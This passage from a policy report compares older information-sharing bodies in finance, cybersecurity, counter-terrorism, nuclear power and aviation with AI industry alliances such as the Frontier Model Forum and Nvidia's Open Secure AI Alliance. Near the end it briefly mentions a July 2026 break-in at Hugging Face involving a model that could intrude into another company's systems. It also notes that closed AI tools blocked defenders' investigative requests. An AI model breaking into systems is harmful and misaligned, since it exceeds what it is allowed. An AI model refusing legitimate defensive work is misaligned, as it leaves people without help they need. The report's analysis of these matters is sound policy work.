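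SAFE could borrow more from FS-ISAC than the Frontier Model Forum could, because the Forum has only six members and they could often guess who sent an unsigned alert. Banks compete on loans and accounts, so a bank that warns others about a fraudulent email gives its rivals little they can use against it. In 2014 the US banking regulators also recommended that institutions of all sizes join FS-ISAC, and a bank that ignores the recommendation can expect questions at its next examination.

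### The Cyber Threat Alliance and its minimum contribution

Security vendors are closer to AI developers in that the information they share is part of what they sell. Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet, McAfee and Symantec started the Cyber Threat Alliance in 2014 as an informal group. It became a non-profit in 2017, according to a CyberScoop opinion piece by Neil Jenkins that presented the alliance as an example of sharing that works.

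Its central rule addresses free riding and is the same as the contribution rule from the sharing game. Every member has to connect to a common platform and meet a minimum sharing requirement, according to the ISAO Standards Organization, which supports information-sharing groups. A member that falls short can lose access to what the others send.

Contributions are hard to measure. The first version of the rule, in 2014, called for about 1,000 new malware samples a day. Such a count is easy to check, but it rewards volume. From 2017 the alliance used an automated platform that scored submissions and gave credit for context, such as the stage of an attack in which a file or address appeared.

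A scoring system can still reward the wrong reports. In a hypothetical scheme, members earn 1 point for a bare internet address and 5 for an address with an explanation of the attack, and each member needs 5,000 points a week. A company can meet that requirement with 5,000 bare addresses or 1,000 explained ones. If adding an explanation makes a report more than five times as much work, the company saves effort by sending bare addresses, though its competitors would learn more from the explained ones. The alliance would have to adjust the points whenever members found an easy way to earn them.

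Members also share research before they publish it, which no point system can force them to do. In May 2018 Cisco was preparing to reveal VPNFilter, malware that had infected at least 500,000 routers and storage devices. It briefed other members first so that they could have protections ready for their customers when the news came out. Cisco kept the credit for the discovery, which probably made sharing easier.

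The Cyber Threat Alliance differs sharply from the Frontier Model Forum on this point. It says its mission includes protecting end users, and its members build the data they receive into products that do so. They compete on how well they use the data. If everyone in the earlier example had agreed to allow this before firm A sent its 4,000 messages, firm B could have sold its filter without a dispute.

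Control depends more on money and staff than it does at FS-ISAC. Charter members commit the most of both and in return get a guaranteed board seat and take part in the alliance's governing committees, according to the alliance's description of its membership classes, quoted in a MalwareTips forum post, *How threat intelligence is shared between vendors*. The companies that can most easily meet a high minimum therefore help run the body that applies it. They could raise the minimum until a smaller rival no longer qualified, and the change would look like a measure against free riding.

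A minimum number of reports would work badly for severe AI incidents. Security vendors see new malware every day, so it is suspicious when one reports nothing, but an AI developer may go months without a serious incident. A weekly quota would bring in trivial jailbreaks. A minimum for effort makes more sense. An alliance could require each member to search its test records every quarter, using the kind of search Anthropic did in July 2026, and to report the result even when it found nothing. Akrites already counts one form of effort by asking members for engineers.

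### GIFCT and the founders' seats

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017 and kept control of it even as it came to depend on many others. They turned it into an independent non-profit after a gunman broadcast his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019.

GIFCT's main tool is a database of hashes of terrorist images, videos and documents. A hash is a number calculated from a file, and nobody can rebuild the file from it. When one platform finds an attack video, it can add the video's hash to the database. Other platforms can then recognise the video by checking new uploads against the database, without receiving a copy of the video or any user's data from a competitor. According to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026), only companies that have signed an information-sharing agreement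 can use the database.

Platforms do not have to remove content that matches. Each one reviews the content and applies its own policy. New_ Public's *The terrorism database big platforms rely on* called the lack of an enforcement mechanism, or of any standard for speedy removal, one of several big gaps in the system. It also raised the concern that companies can use membership as a convenient excuse by citing it as proof that they take safety seriously.

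But with automatic removal, if one company wrongly added a journalist's video, every platform would delete it. Civil-society groups warned in an open letter published by the Association for Progressive Communications (APC) that moderation systems often fail to tell incitement from legitimate reporting on human rights abuses. Members could correct such errors by commenting on each other's entries, yet by the end of 2025 only about 2% of the database's 2.4 million hashes had any feedback.

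The founders held power through the board, which in 2023 still consisted of Meta, Microsoft, X (formerly Twitter) and YouTube, according to GIFCT's *Annual Report 2023* (2024), although GIFCT had more than 25 member companies. The board companies supplied the operating budget. An advisory committee of outside experts and governments could make recommendations but had no vote. The civil-society groups had complained in their letter that being transparent only with this committee was not enough.

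Disputes over X and TikTok tested this arrangement. After Elon Musk bought Twitter (now X) in 2022, the company dismissed much of its safety staff but kept its seat on the board. According to a Reuters account in Khaleej Times, The Sunday Times reported in August 2024 that members thought X's seat undermined the group's credibility, partly because of Hamas content on the platform. X and GIFCT did not immediately comment. The following month Wired published an investigation of conflict inside the group over X's role and over TikTok. TikTok had sought membership, but the founders' board had kept it out.

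GIFCT's public membership criteria include a ban on terrorist content, regular transparency reports and a commitment to human rights. An applicant that meets them still needs the board's confirmation, so TikTok's admission depended on a board that included its closest competitors. The refusal also put members at a disadvantage, because it kept a platform with more than a billion users outside the exchange, and an attack video can spread from there to other platforms.

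Much of this changed within about a year. TikTok and Anthropic joined in 2025, and X left. GIFCT said X left to focus on its internal safety work. GIFCT had revised its governance in 2024 to allow up to two elected board members with one-year terms, and at the end of 2025 the members elected Discord and Twitch. It also introduced compulsory dues so that its budget would depend less on the founders. GIFCT attributes the new seats to a 2021 human rights assessment that recommended a broader board. The press reports may have sped up these changes, but the timing alone can't prove it.

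The reform is modest because the founders keep three of the board's five seats. According to GIFCT's *Governance*, these founders are Meta, Microsoft and YouTube, and Meta chairs the board in 2026. They can win any simple-majority vote if they agree, while some 36 other members share the two elected seats. Twitch holds one of those seats, but it belongs to Amazon and is hardly a small company.

The founders' position also affects emergencies. When an attacker broadcasts a killing, GIFCT can declare a "Perpetrator Content Incident" if its board formally decides to. Members can then add hashes of the footage to the database under a label for that attack. GIFCT activated its emergency procedures 14 times in 2025 but made this declaration only twice, after stabbings in Finland and Russia. The narrow trigger keeps out material that merely relates to an attack. A similar vote on an AI warning would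 have to exclude the company involved.

Of the five older bodies, GIFCT probably resembles the Frontier Model Forum most. Both were founded by a few rich companies that fund them and sit on their boards, and membership in either improves a company's reputation. The Forum could also face a problem like the one GIFCT had with X. Tech Policy Press' *Platform Convergence and the Limits of Technical Solutions to Counter Online Hate* noted that several of GIFCT's founders had cut their safety staff and changed their policies. If a founder of the Forum did the same, the other five would have to either tolerate it or expel a competitor, and they have published no procedure for expulsion. Requiring founders to pass the admission test again every three years to keep their seats would at least make the decision routine.

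### Nuclear operators and confidential inspections

The main tools of these four bodies (alerts, points, hashes and declarations) all depend on what members choose to send. American nuclear operators, by contrast, let their peers inspect their plants. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island that March. Every operator of a commercial US reactor belongs to INPO, and chief executives of the member companies make up its board.

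About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers from other operators spends roughly two weeks at each plant. The team watches people work, interviews them, compares their practices with the best in the industry, and grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO does not release the grade or the report to the public, but it presents both to the company's chief executive, who then cannot deny knowing the findings.

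In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees described how INPO's president also showed the grades to the other chief executives at a yearly meeting, plant by plant and with names. An executive whose plant had a poor grade had to sit among people whose own reactors might close if that plant had an accident. Operators face financial pressure as well as embarrassment. Their mutual insurer takes INPO's evaluations into account when it sets premiums, and under federal law each operator can owe up to about $160 million per reactor for a large accident at another operator's plant. This liability is similar to the charge for other members' losses that Gordon and colleagues proposed.

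Even this peer pressure could fail for years. INPO repeatedly criticised the management of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did too little in response. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty in the control room. INPO then told the company's leadership bluntly that top management was at fault, and in 1988 the president and the chief executive left. Peer pressure achieved a change that the regulator could not easily have ordered, but only after the regulator had closed the plant.

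INPO gave the NRC reports on safety-related events on condition that the NRC not publish them. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, demanded the reports under the Freedom of Information Act. A federal appeals court ruled for the NRC in 1992, by seven votes to four, holding that the government may withhold commercial information that a company supplies voluntarily and would not normally make public. The ruling allowed operators to stay frank with INPO, and INPO with the regulator, but people who lived near a reactor still could not read what inspectors thought of it.

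The inspections could also miss serious damage. In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the lid of the reactor vessel. About a centimetre of steel lining had kept the hot water in. The corrosion had gone on for years, despite regular visits by both INPO and the NRC.

Other industries have found INPO hard to copy. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a US presidential commission recommended in 2011 that oil companies create a similar institute. It warned that oil companies had more commercial secrets to protect from one another than nuclear plant operators, most of which were regional monopolies in 1979. The commission also wanted the institute to be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobby group, but the companies set up their safety centre within that group.

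Like nuclear operators, AI developers fear that one firm's accident will lead to restrictions on all of them, as the calls for curbs after July 2026 showed. But an engineer from a rival who spent two weeks inside an AI laboratory would leave with its most valuable secrets. An alliance could instead employ permanent inspectors, bar them from working for a developer for some years after they leave, and circulate only the grades. It would still lack an equivalent of the NRC with the power to close a laboratory whose chief executive ignores a bad grade.

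### Pilots and NASA's reporting system

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood the controller's clearance. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and just missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to TWA's.

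The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) opened a reporting programme in 1975 and offered pilots protection from penalties. Many pilots did not trust it, because the same agency could take away their licences. In 1976 the FAA handed the job of collecting reports to NASA, which had aviation experts but no power to punish anyone. The FAA still pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), and NASA runs it.

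A pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin attendant fills in a form with a detachable strip for name and contact details. Analysts at NASA read the report and may phone the sender with questions. They then date-stamp the strip, send it back, and remove anything in the report that could identify the people involved. The returned strip is the sender's only proof of having filed, and NASA no longer has a name that the FAA could demand. The edited report goes into a public database, and NASA sends alerts about urgent hazards to whoever can fix them.

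The immunity is narrower than people often assume. FAA rules forbid the agency to use the reports for enforcement, except in cases of accidents and crimes, which NASA passes on to the authorities with the name attached. If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, it can still record the violation against the pilot. It waives the fine or suspension if the pilot

- filed the report within 10 days of the violation, or of learning about it
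- did not break the rule deliberately
- was qualified to fly
- has had no other violation on record in the past five years.

A pilot who strays into restricted airspace by mistake therefore has a strong reason to report it to NASA that evening, while a pilot who enters deliberately gains nothing by reporting. The FAA gives up some penalties, mostly for violations it would never have heard of, and receives an account of how each mistake happened.

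ASRS cannot make anyone act on the reports it collects. On 29 January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Pilots had reported close calls with helicopters there to ASRS for years. In March 2025 federal accident investigators reported, from other data, that airliners and helicopters near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024. The FAA had the information but left the helicopter route in place until after the collision. SAFE, which is modeled on aviation, could fail in the same way if nobody has to answer its recommendations. A simple remedy would be to require each member to state publicly within 60 days whether it will adopt a recommendation and, if not, why.

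Removing names from reports hides who filed them better in aviation than it would among a few AI developers, because hundreds of thousands of people fly similar aircraft to the same airports. Aviation's immunity for people who report is also hard to transfer, because the FAA could waive its own penalties, but only legislators can limit the lawsuits that an AI company fears.

Pilots report to NASA as individuals, without asking their airline, whereas SAFE would take reports from companies. An AI reporting system could also accept confidential reports from individual engineers and testers, who often see a near miss before company lawyers do. Developers would object that employees might reveal trade secrets. A neutral recipient with its own technical staff could remove those, but developers would have to trust it as much as pilots trust NASA.

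### Control, motives and exclusion

Exclusion is most useful at the Cyber Threat Alliance, where it is the penalty for not contributing. At GIFCT, the power to refuse applicants did more harm than good, at least while TikTok was outside. A nuclear operator could hardly leave INPO because of how its insurer and regulator would react. NASA gains nothing by excluding people who send in reports, because a pilot who sends in a useless one takes nothing from the others.

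| Body | Who controls it | What makes members share | Who can exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| FS-ISAC | A board that members elect from a nominated slate | Unsigned alerts, no access for regulators, useful warnings in return | The board, for breaches of the rules |
| Cyber Threat Alliance | A board with guaranteed seats for charter members | A minimum contribution in exchange for access | The alliance, if a member falls short |
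| GIFCT | Three founders and up to two elected members | Shared tools and reputation; no duty to contribute | The board, when a company applies |
| INPO | Chief executives of the member companies | Inspections, pressure from other executives, insurance premiums, fear of the regulator | INPO, though the regulator's power to close a plant matters more |
| ASRS | NASA, with money from the FAA | Removal of names and a waiver of some penalties | Nobody; accidents and crimes lose their protection |

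## What measurements of sharing and committee voting show

These histories help explain why members share, but not how much they share or whether their warnings stop attacks. Government auditors and computer scientists have tried to measure both. An economist has also measured how commercial interests affect the speed of committee decisions.

### Participation in the US government's exchange

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has run Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) since 2016. AIS lets participants' computers exchange threat indicators, such as the addresses of attacking servers. It is free and has no minimum contribution, so an organisation can receive indicators without sharing any.

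In September 2024, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the number of participants had fallen from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022. The number of indicators they shared fell by 93%, according to The Record. The inspector general's 2025 audit, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*, extended the figures to 2024.

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators shared |
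|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

Single participants caused the two largest swings since 2020 in the number of indicators shared. A federal body that had shared about 9 million indicators stopped taking part in 2022, and the total fell by 9.1 million. In March 2024 a private security platform joined and began passing on its clients' data. It supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal collection. Without it, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million. The official total seems to count many indicators twice, because the platform added roughly 4.4 million to each collection.

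The 2024 audit attributed the loss of participants partly to CISA's lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping organisations that supply data. Some may also have left because the data was poor. DHS OIG (2022) had found that CISA attracted more participants in 2019 and 2020 but made limited progress on the quality of the information, and a year later half of the participants had left.

Participants may also have moved to other channels. IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) concluded that sharing improved in 2023 and 2024, when AIS had about a third of its peak membership. The Treasury, for example, did not use AIS to receive indicators and launched its own feed for financial firms in May 2024. But the joint report mainly assessed whether agencies complied with the 2015 Act, and some of its evidence was limited. The Homeland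 Security auditors used a sample of 34 indicators, out of more than 11 million, to judge whether CISA shared them promptly.

An alliance that publishes its total number of warnings should therefore also publish how many came from its largest contributor. Otherwise, members may not notice how much they depend on one firm until it leaves.

### Overlap between threat feeds

Security companies also sell indicators. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared the feeds of two leading vendors with each other and with four large open feeds, and found almost no overlap. Even for 22 groups of attackers that both vendors claimed to track, the average overlap was 2.5% to 4.0%. When both vendors listed the same indicator, one listed it on average a month after the other.

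A method that ecologists use to count fish shows what such a small overlap could mean. Suppose two vendors each list 1,000 addresses for one group of attackers, and 30 addresses are on both lists. Vendor B has found 3% of the addresses that vendor A knows. If B has also found about 3% of all the group's addresses, the group has about 33,000, and the two vendors together know about 6% of them. This estimate assumes that the vendors search independently. If they watch different countries or industries, their lists will overlap less and the estimate will be too high.

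Low overlap is a good reason to share, since each vendor in the example could nearly double its list. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) instead concludes from the same figures that paid feeds add little coverage beyond public sources. That would follow only if most of the unshared indicators were wrong or useless, which can't be determined from overlap alone.

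### The volume, speed and quality of shared data

In *Sharing cyber threat intelligence*, Jin, Kim and colleagues (2024) examined 6.4 million distinct records that ten public sources shared between October 2014 and April 2023. They checked how many were duplicates, how quickly the sources published them and whether the contents were correct.

The sources published an average of 2,063 distinct records a day, while one testing institute registers more than 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs daily. About 38% of the original records repeated something the same source had already published. Only 4% repeated another source's data, which fits the low overlap Bouwman and colleagues found.

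How quickly the sources published information depended on its type. They published 72% of malicious web addresses no later than the day the addresses appeared on VirusTotal, a widely used scanning service. They took much longer to identify malicious files. Only two sources ever listed the original file of WannaCry, the ransomware that spread around the world in 2017. They did so 96 and 109 days after its first detection, when most organisations could already have learned about it from the news.

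Few records contained anything a defender could use without further work. Only 0.09% of the indicators included a ready-made rule for detecting an attack, and 19% of the entries naming an attacker were incorrect. Jin and colleagues also found that the data depended heavily on a few sources. One source, which had supplied more than half of the records in an older format, stopped publishing in June 2022.

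These results may not apply to AI alliances, because the researchers excluded 19 services that were closed or charged a fee. A private group can demand better reports and remove members that send poor ones. The study also didn't measure how many attacks the data stopped.

The COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a volunteer group formed during the pandemic, offers some evidence that a narrow subject helps. Its roughly 4,000 members compiled a list of malicious web domains. Bouwman and Le Pochat, in *Helping hands* (2022), found that existing detection systems had already flagged 58.4% of the domains when the group listed them, but only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19. The volunteers therefore added most on the subject that had brought them together, which supports the Frontier Model Forum's case for a narrow scope. However, other systems would also not have flagged a harmless domain that a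 volunteer listed by mistake, so novelty is an imperfect measure of usefulness.

### Tracing who passes information on

In *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested what security companies do with a new threat. They sent each of 30 vendors a different harmless program built to look suspicious. Whenever somebody ran a copy, it contacted a web address that revealed which vendor had first received the program and how it had travelled.

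Twenty of the 30 programs were run, and nearly all of those first ran within half an hour. But only 17% of the vendors shared what they extracted. Four central companies collected and redistributed much of the information, while most of the others used it without passing it on. One antivirus company apparently waited about two days before sharing. Because of such delays, blocking or suspending a suspicious address took up to 20% longer.

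The experiment gives more direct evidence of free riding than a count of shared records, because the researchers knew what each vendor had received. It could still miss sharing if a vendor sent the program to a partner that neither ran it nor looked up the address. Vendors can have a commercial reason to delay sharing, since customers may pay more for information that competitors don't have yet.

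An AI alliance could adapt this method. With members' consent, an independent tester could stage harmless incidents in their test systems and count how many lead to a report. This would estimate *p*, the probability in the sharing game that other firms notice when one withholds information. It would also show whether a member that didn't report an incident had missed it or had found it and withheld it.

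### What members say about sharing

For the 2025 audit, DHS OIG asked 135 AIS participants (25 federal bodies and 110 others) for their views. The auditors did not choose them as a statistical sample. Only ten replied, all private organisations, and they described AIS as useful. The approval rate among all 135 could be anywhere from 7% to 100%, depending on the views of those who did not reply. Organisations that valued the service may also have been more willing to answer.

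CISA officials gave the auditors a longer list of obstacles, based on what participants had told them. Some federal bodies would share only with other federal bodies. Some lacked the staff to prepare their information for outsiders or thought they had nothing new to offer. Recipients could handle the number of indicators but struggled to pick out those relevant to their industry. According to Mondaq, an earlier joint report had also criticised AIS for sending everyone "one all-inclusive feed" with too little context. CISA has since added a score to help recipients choose which indicators to use.

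Fear of competitors and lawsuits is largely absent from this list, though it dominates the debate about AI companies. Its absence is weak evidence that the fear is unimportant, because the list mainly concerns federal bodies, which do not compete for customers as companies do. Researchers would need to survey companies, including those that have left or never joined, to test whether the fear matters.

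People who use shared information can also find its quality hard to judge. Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid feeds and found that most evaluated the feeds informally rather than with the measures researchers propose. The interviewees were customers of commercial vendors, so their answers offer little evidence about why alliance members withhold information. But an alliance will struggle to enforce a contribution rule if its members cannot tell good reports from poor ones.

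Surveys and audits can also miss private contacts. *Sharing, Compared* (Chi, 2024) notes that people often overlook the time analysts spend building relationships with colleagues elsewhere. If an engineer phones a friend at another company about an attack, AIS has no record of the call. Commercial bias is another problem. *Assessing the ROI of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) found that companies selling threat-intelligence products sponsor much of the research on whether those products are worth their cost.

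### Commercial conflict and slower committees

Evidence on committee decisions comes mainly from the IETF, the internet standards body, whose working groups seek rough consensus instead of counting votes. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2012) examined why the IETF's production of standards slowed between 1993 and 2003, as the internet became a large commercial market.

Simcoe measured commercial involvement by the share of a working group's email that came from company addresses. The study compared proposed standards with documents that the IETF publishes only for information. Both pass through similar procedures, but companies have more reason to fight over a standard because it can favour one firm's technology. Simcoe linked the slowdown in standards to conflicts over who would gain from them. If more complicated technology had been the only cause, both kinds of document should have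 taken longer.

This result supports the prediction that agreement becomes harder when members want different outcomes, even if the voting rule stays the same. The comparison with informational documents makes it more convincing than a before-and-after count would. Still, companies choose which groups to join, and may choose those with the most difficult or valuable decisions. The extra time could also have improved some standards.

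For AI alliances, the finding is more relevant to common standards than to urgent warnings. Three developers writing a test for SAFA could each favour the version that their own model passes most easily. They would have less to argue about when sharing the address of a server that is attacking all of them. But Simcoe did not compare consensus with majority voting, so the study can't show whether a different voting rule would have prevented the delay.

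### How to measure the effect of a rule

None of these studies isolates the effect of a governance rule. Organisations choose which groups to join, and those with capable security teams may be both more likely to join and better at stopping attacks, so members may suffer fewer break-ins even if the alliance's rules have little effect. The amount of data shared is a poor measure of its value, since one report about a serious flaw can matter more than a million addresses. When a warning prevents an attack, often nobody can tell whether the attack would otherwise have succeeded.

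Rules also tend to come in combinations. AIS has a government host, no minimum contribution and a policy of hiding the sender's identity. A study that compared AIS with the Cyber Threat Alliance could not show which of these differences affected sharing.

A sudden change to one rule can give better evidence. The 2015 information-sharing Act lapsed twice, so researchers could compare the number of indicators in AIS before, during and after each lapse. CISA officials had expected the volume to fall if the Act expired. *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) says that a recent Government Accountability Office report covered the Act's renewal but did not mention the lapses. Even a careful comparison would be hard to interpret, because the longer lapse coincided with a government shutdown and the other lasted only a few days.

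OpenSSF's adoption of "lazy consensus" in 2024 would make a cleaner test, because it changed the rule for online votes but not for votes at meetings. With access to the board's records, researchers could check whether online decisions sped up after the change while meeting decisions did not. They should also count how often the board later reversed a decision, because a faster rule may lead to more mistakes.

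A large alliance could run an experiment in which a computer randomly assigns one of two release rules to each non-urgent warning a member submits. Under the first rule, the board would have to approve the warning by majority vote. Under the second, the warning would go out after ten days unless a majority voted to stop it. The sender would not know which rule applied until after submitting, so the two sets of warnings should be similar. Urgent warnings would go out immediately and stay outside the experiment.

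An independent tester would then check how many members had fixed the flaw 30 days after the report arrived. Suppose the typical member fixes the flaw after 50% of warnings under the first rule and 70% under the second. If each warning counts as one observation, the researchers would need about 93 warnings under each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. An alliance with 120 members might collect the total of 186 suitable warnings in a year or two, but the six-member Frontier Model Forum probably could not.

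This experiment would measure what happens to a warning after a firm submits it, but not whether the rule discourages firms from submitting warnings. To measure that, researchers would have to assign different rules to whole groups and announce them in advance. For example, 20 industry groups could introduce a minimum contribution in random order, one each month. Researchers could then stage incidents and check whether members of groups that already had the rule reported more of what they found than members of groups still waiting for it.

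## What the AI alliances have done since 2025

No AI alliance appears to have run an experiment of this kind. The evidence on how well these groups work comes from their own announcements, testimony to Congress and press reports. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), whose members signed their sharing agreement in March 2025, has the longest record of sharing.

### The Forum's first year of sharing

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, members had shared information about flaws, threats and capabilities of concern, the kinds of information the agreement covers. Examples include collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum wrote that the exchange had helped members make their models safer and more secure.

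These are the Forum's own conclusions, and it published no figures to support them. Outsiders can't tell how many reports members exchanged, whether all six contributed, or how long recipients took to fix the flaws reported to them. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a count for each company would show whose models had the most reported flaws, but a yearly total and a typical repair time would not expose any company.

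The most specific result concerns dual-use prompts, questions that could come from either an honest user or an attacker. For example, someone who asks what makes a virus more infectious may be developing a vaccine or a weapon. The Forum used shared information to write guidance on how models should answer such questions and to build datasets for testing the models. Each developer sees only the questions put to its own models, so six developers together can cover cases that one would miss. As of February, the Forum intended to say more about this work later in the year.

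In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), Meserole told a House subcommittee in June that the Forum had also allocated more than $10 million to AI security research and to evaluations since its founding. He urged Congress to strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones, and to value the usefulness of reports over their number. The first recommendation is in Meserole's interest because he runs one of the existing channels. The second fits the experience of users of the US government's Automated Indicator Sharing, who struggled to find the relevant indicators.

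The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a hard test of the agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed it, and a model that can break into another company's systems clearly has a capability of concern. But Anthropic searched its own records in response to OpenAI's public statement. OpenAI may also have warned the other members privately, but if it did, the warning doesn't seem to have started Anthropic's search any sooner.

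The Forum also plans to try sharing information with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. Meserole described the sharing agreement as a "side agreement", so an outsider could perhaps sign it without meeting the Forum's membership criteria or paying for its work. That would help a developer like firm D in the earlier example, which had the same flaw as its competitors and heard about it six weeks later. The outsider would still have no seat on the board, which can change the agreement's terms.

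Each added recipient increases members' risk of a leak. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking a report, a report sent to five firms leaks about 5% of the time, and one sent to ten firms almost 10% of the time. The Forum could let the sender of each report decide whether outsiders receive it. Senders would probably keep their most sensitive reports among the six, but outsiders would get more than they do now.

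### Exchanging data on copied models

In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation". Distillation means training one model on another's answers. The companies call it adversarial when the copier breaks the terms of service, for example by opening thousands of fake accounts.

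Suppose a copier uses the same network of accounts at all three companies, and each company working alone has a 40% chance of noticing it. If any company that notices it tells the other two, all three can block it 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³). A careful copier can reduce the advantage of sharing by using different names, payment cards and internet addresses at each company.

How much the companies exchange is uncertain. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, while Meserole has testified that members had not discussed how to counter distillation. Both accounts could be right if the companies share a few signs of suspicious activity and each decides separately how to respond.

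The exchange also raises the question of whether copying is a security threat or a commercial one. Meserole argues that a copied model acquires the original's abilities without its safeguards. A foreign developer could use distillation to catch up faster, and hackers working for its government could use the copied model against the United States. If the developer releases the copy openly, any criminal can run it without a company watching for misuse.

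This argument is sound within limits, but Meserole's evidence for it is weaker. He cites attacks that used models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that others have accused of distilling American models. Those attacks show that criminals use DeepSeek's models, but not that the attacks depended on any abilities copied from American models. Meserole also told Congress that efforts to secure critical infrastructure would be ineffective without action against distillation. That is an overstatement, because a hospital that repairs its servers is safer whichever model an attacker uses.

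Copying also costs the original developer money, because the developer paid for the research and the copier can sell similar answers for less. An alliance that stops copying therefore protects its members from cheaper competitors, even if it acts for security reasons. The cases in this table are invented.

| Who copies what | Danger to the public | Commercial harm to the developer |
|---|---|---|
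| A foreign laboratory copies a model's hacking skills and releases the copy openly | High | High |
| A criminal group copies a model to write malware without safeguards | High | Low |
| A start-up trains a customer-service model on a rival's answers | Low | Possibly high |
| A university copies a small part of a model's behaviour for a study | Low | Low |

If members exchange data to stop the start-up, they are using the alliance to protect their sales. The Forum's category of "threats" covers attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Fake accounts fit that description well, but a paying customer who breaks the terms of service fits it only on a broad reading. The Forum could remove the doubt by limiting the data exchange to cases where copying transfers dangerous abilities. Its published description of the agreement contains no such limit and doesn't mention distillation.

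### The Open Secure AI Alliance from launch to handover

Nvidia's alliance had more than 35 founding partners when it started on 27 July 2026, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members*. About a week later it had more than 120 members, so over two thirds of them had joined after the launch, without a public charter setting out how the group would make decisions. This suggests that joining required little commitment, since a member could sign up and decide later how much to contribute.

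NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* lists two of the FMF's six members, Amazon and Microsoft. It does not list the other four, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but it includes Wiz, a cloud-security company that Google agreed to buy in 2025.

The launch post describes several tools from members. Hewlett Packard Enterprise supports SPIFFE/SPIRE, which lets a computer check an AI agent's identity before giving it access. Hugging Face developed Safetensors, which stores a model's weights in a format that prevents an attacker from hiding a harmful program in the file. Microsoft's MDASH uses several AI agents to find software flaws and prove that an attacker could exploit them.

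These tools are useful, but the alliance deserves little credit for them. Hugging Face released Safetensors in 2022, and Meserole mentioned MDASH in his testimony more than seven weeks before the alliance existed. Nvidia presented one new tool at the launch, NOOA, a framework that makes an agent's behaviour easier to test and trace. The alliance's clearest joint product is the draft of SAFE, written by contributors from several member companies.

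Nvidia bases its main argument for open tools on the break-in at Hugging Face. When Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate, closed AI tools blocked their requests because the tools could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff instead ran GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own computers and used it to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions.

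This incident is good evidence that a defender sometimes needs a model that no outside company can restrict. It also puts the two alliances at odds. Members of the Forum exchange data to stop Chinese developers from copying their models, partly because an open copy would help attackers, while Nvidia's alliance points to an open Chinese model that helped a victim. Open models help both attackers and defenders, and one incident can't show which effect is larger. Developers of closed models can also help defenders they trust by giving them a version with fewer restrictions.

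Many people in the industry had wanted the alliance to have a neutral host. Alan Shimel of the news site Techstrong called for one soon after the launch, and his colleague Vaughan-Nichols wondered in September why Nvidia had not chosen one from the start. The change was fairly small, because the Linux Foundation had been one of the first partners and the alliance already built on two of the foundation's projects, Akrites and OpenSSF.

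The move placed the alliance's work within the Linux Foundation's structure for joint projects. This should make contributing easier for companies that didn't want to donate code to what looked like Nvidia's own project. Nvidia also can no longer close the alliance or change its purpose as easily as a sole founder could.

Other sources of influence are harder to hand over. Nvidia is contributing models, weights, data and research, so its engineers will probably write many of the first drafts. It also sells the chips that many members use to run AI. In the launch post, which it wrote, Nvidia asks governments to treat open models as defensive assets and warns against broad restrictions on them. Nvidia gains from that policy because companies that run open models themselves need to buy or rent chips. The policy may still be right, but members that joined to share security tools have also lent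 their names to it.

An outsider could check Nvidia's influence by measuring how much of the shared code its employees write and approve, and by watching whether the alliance ever adopts a rule that Nvidia opposes. The alliance is probably too young for either test to mean much yet.

### Why three developers joined Akrites and not Nvidia's alliance

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia helped found Akrites in June 2026. A month later, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stayed out of the Open Secure AI Alliance. StorageReview noted their absence but reported no explanation from the companies, so their reasons can only be inferred.

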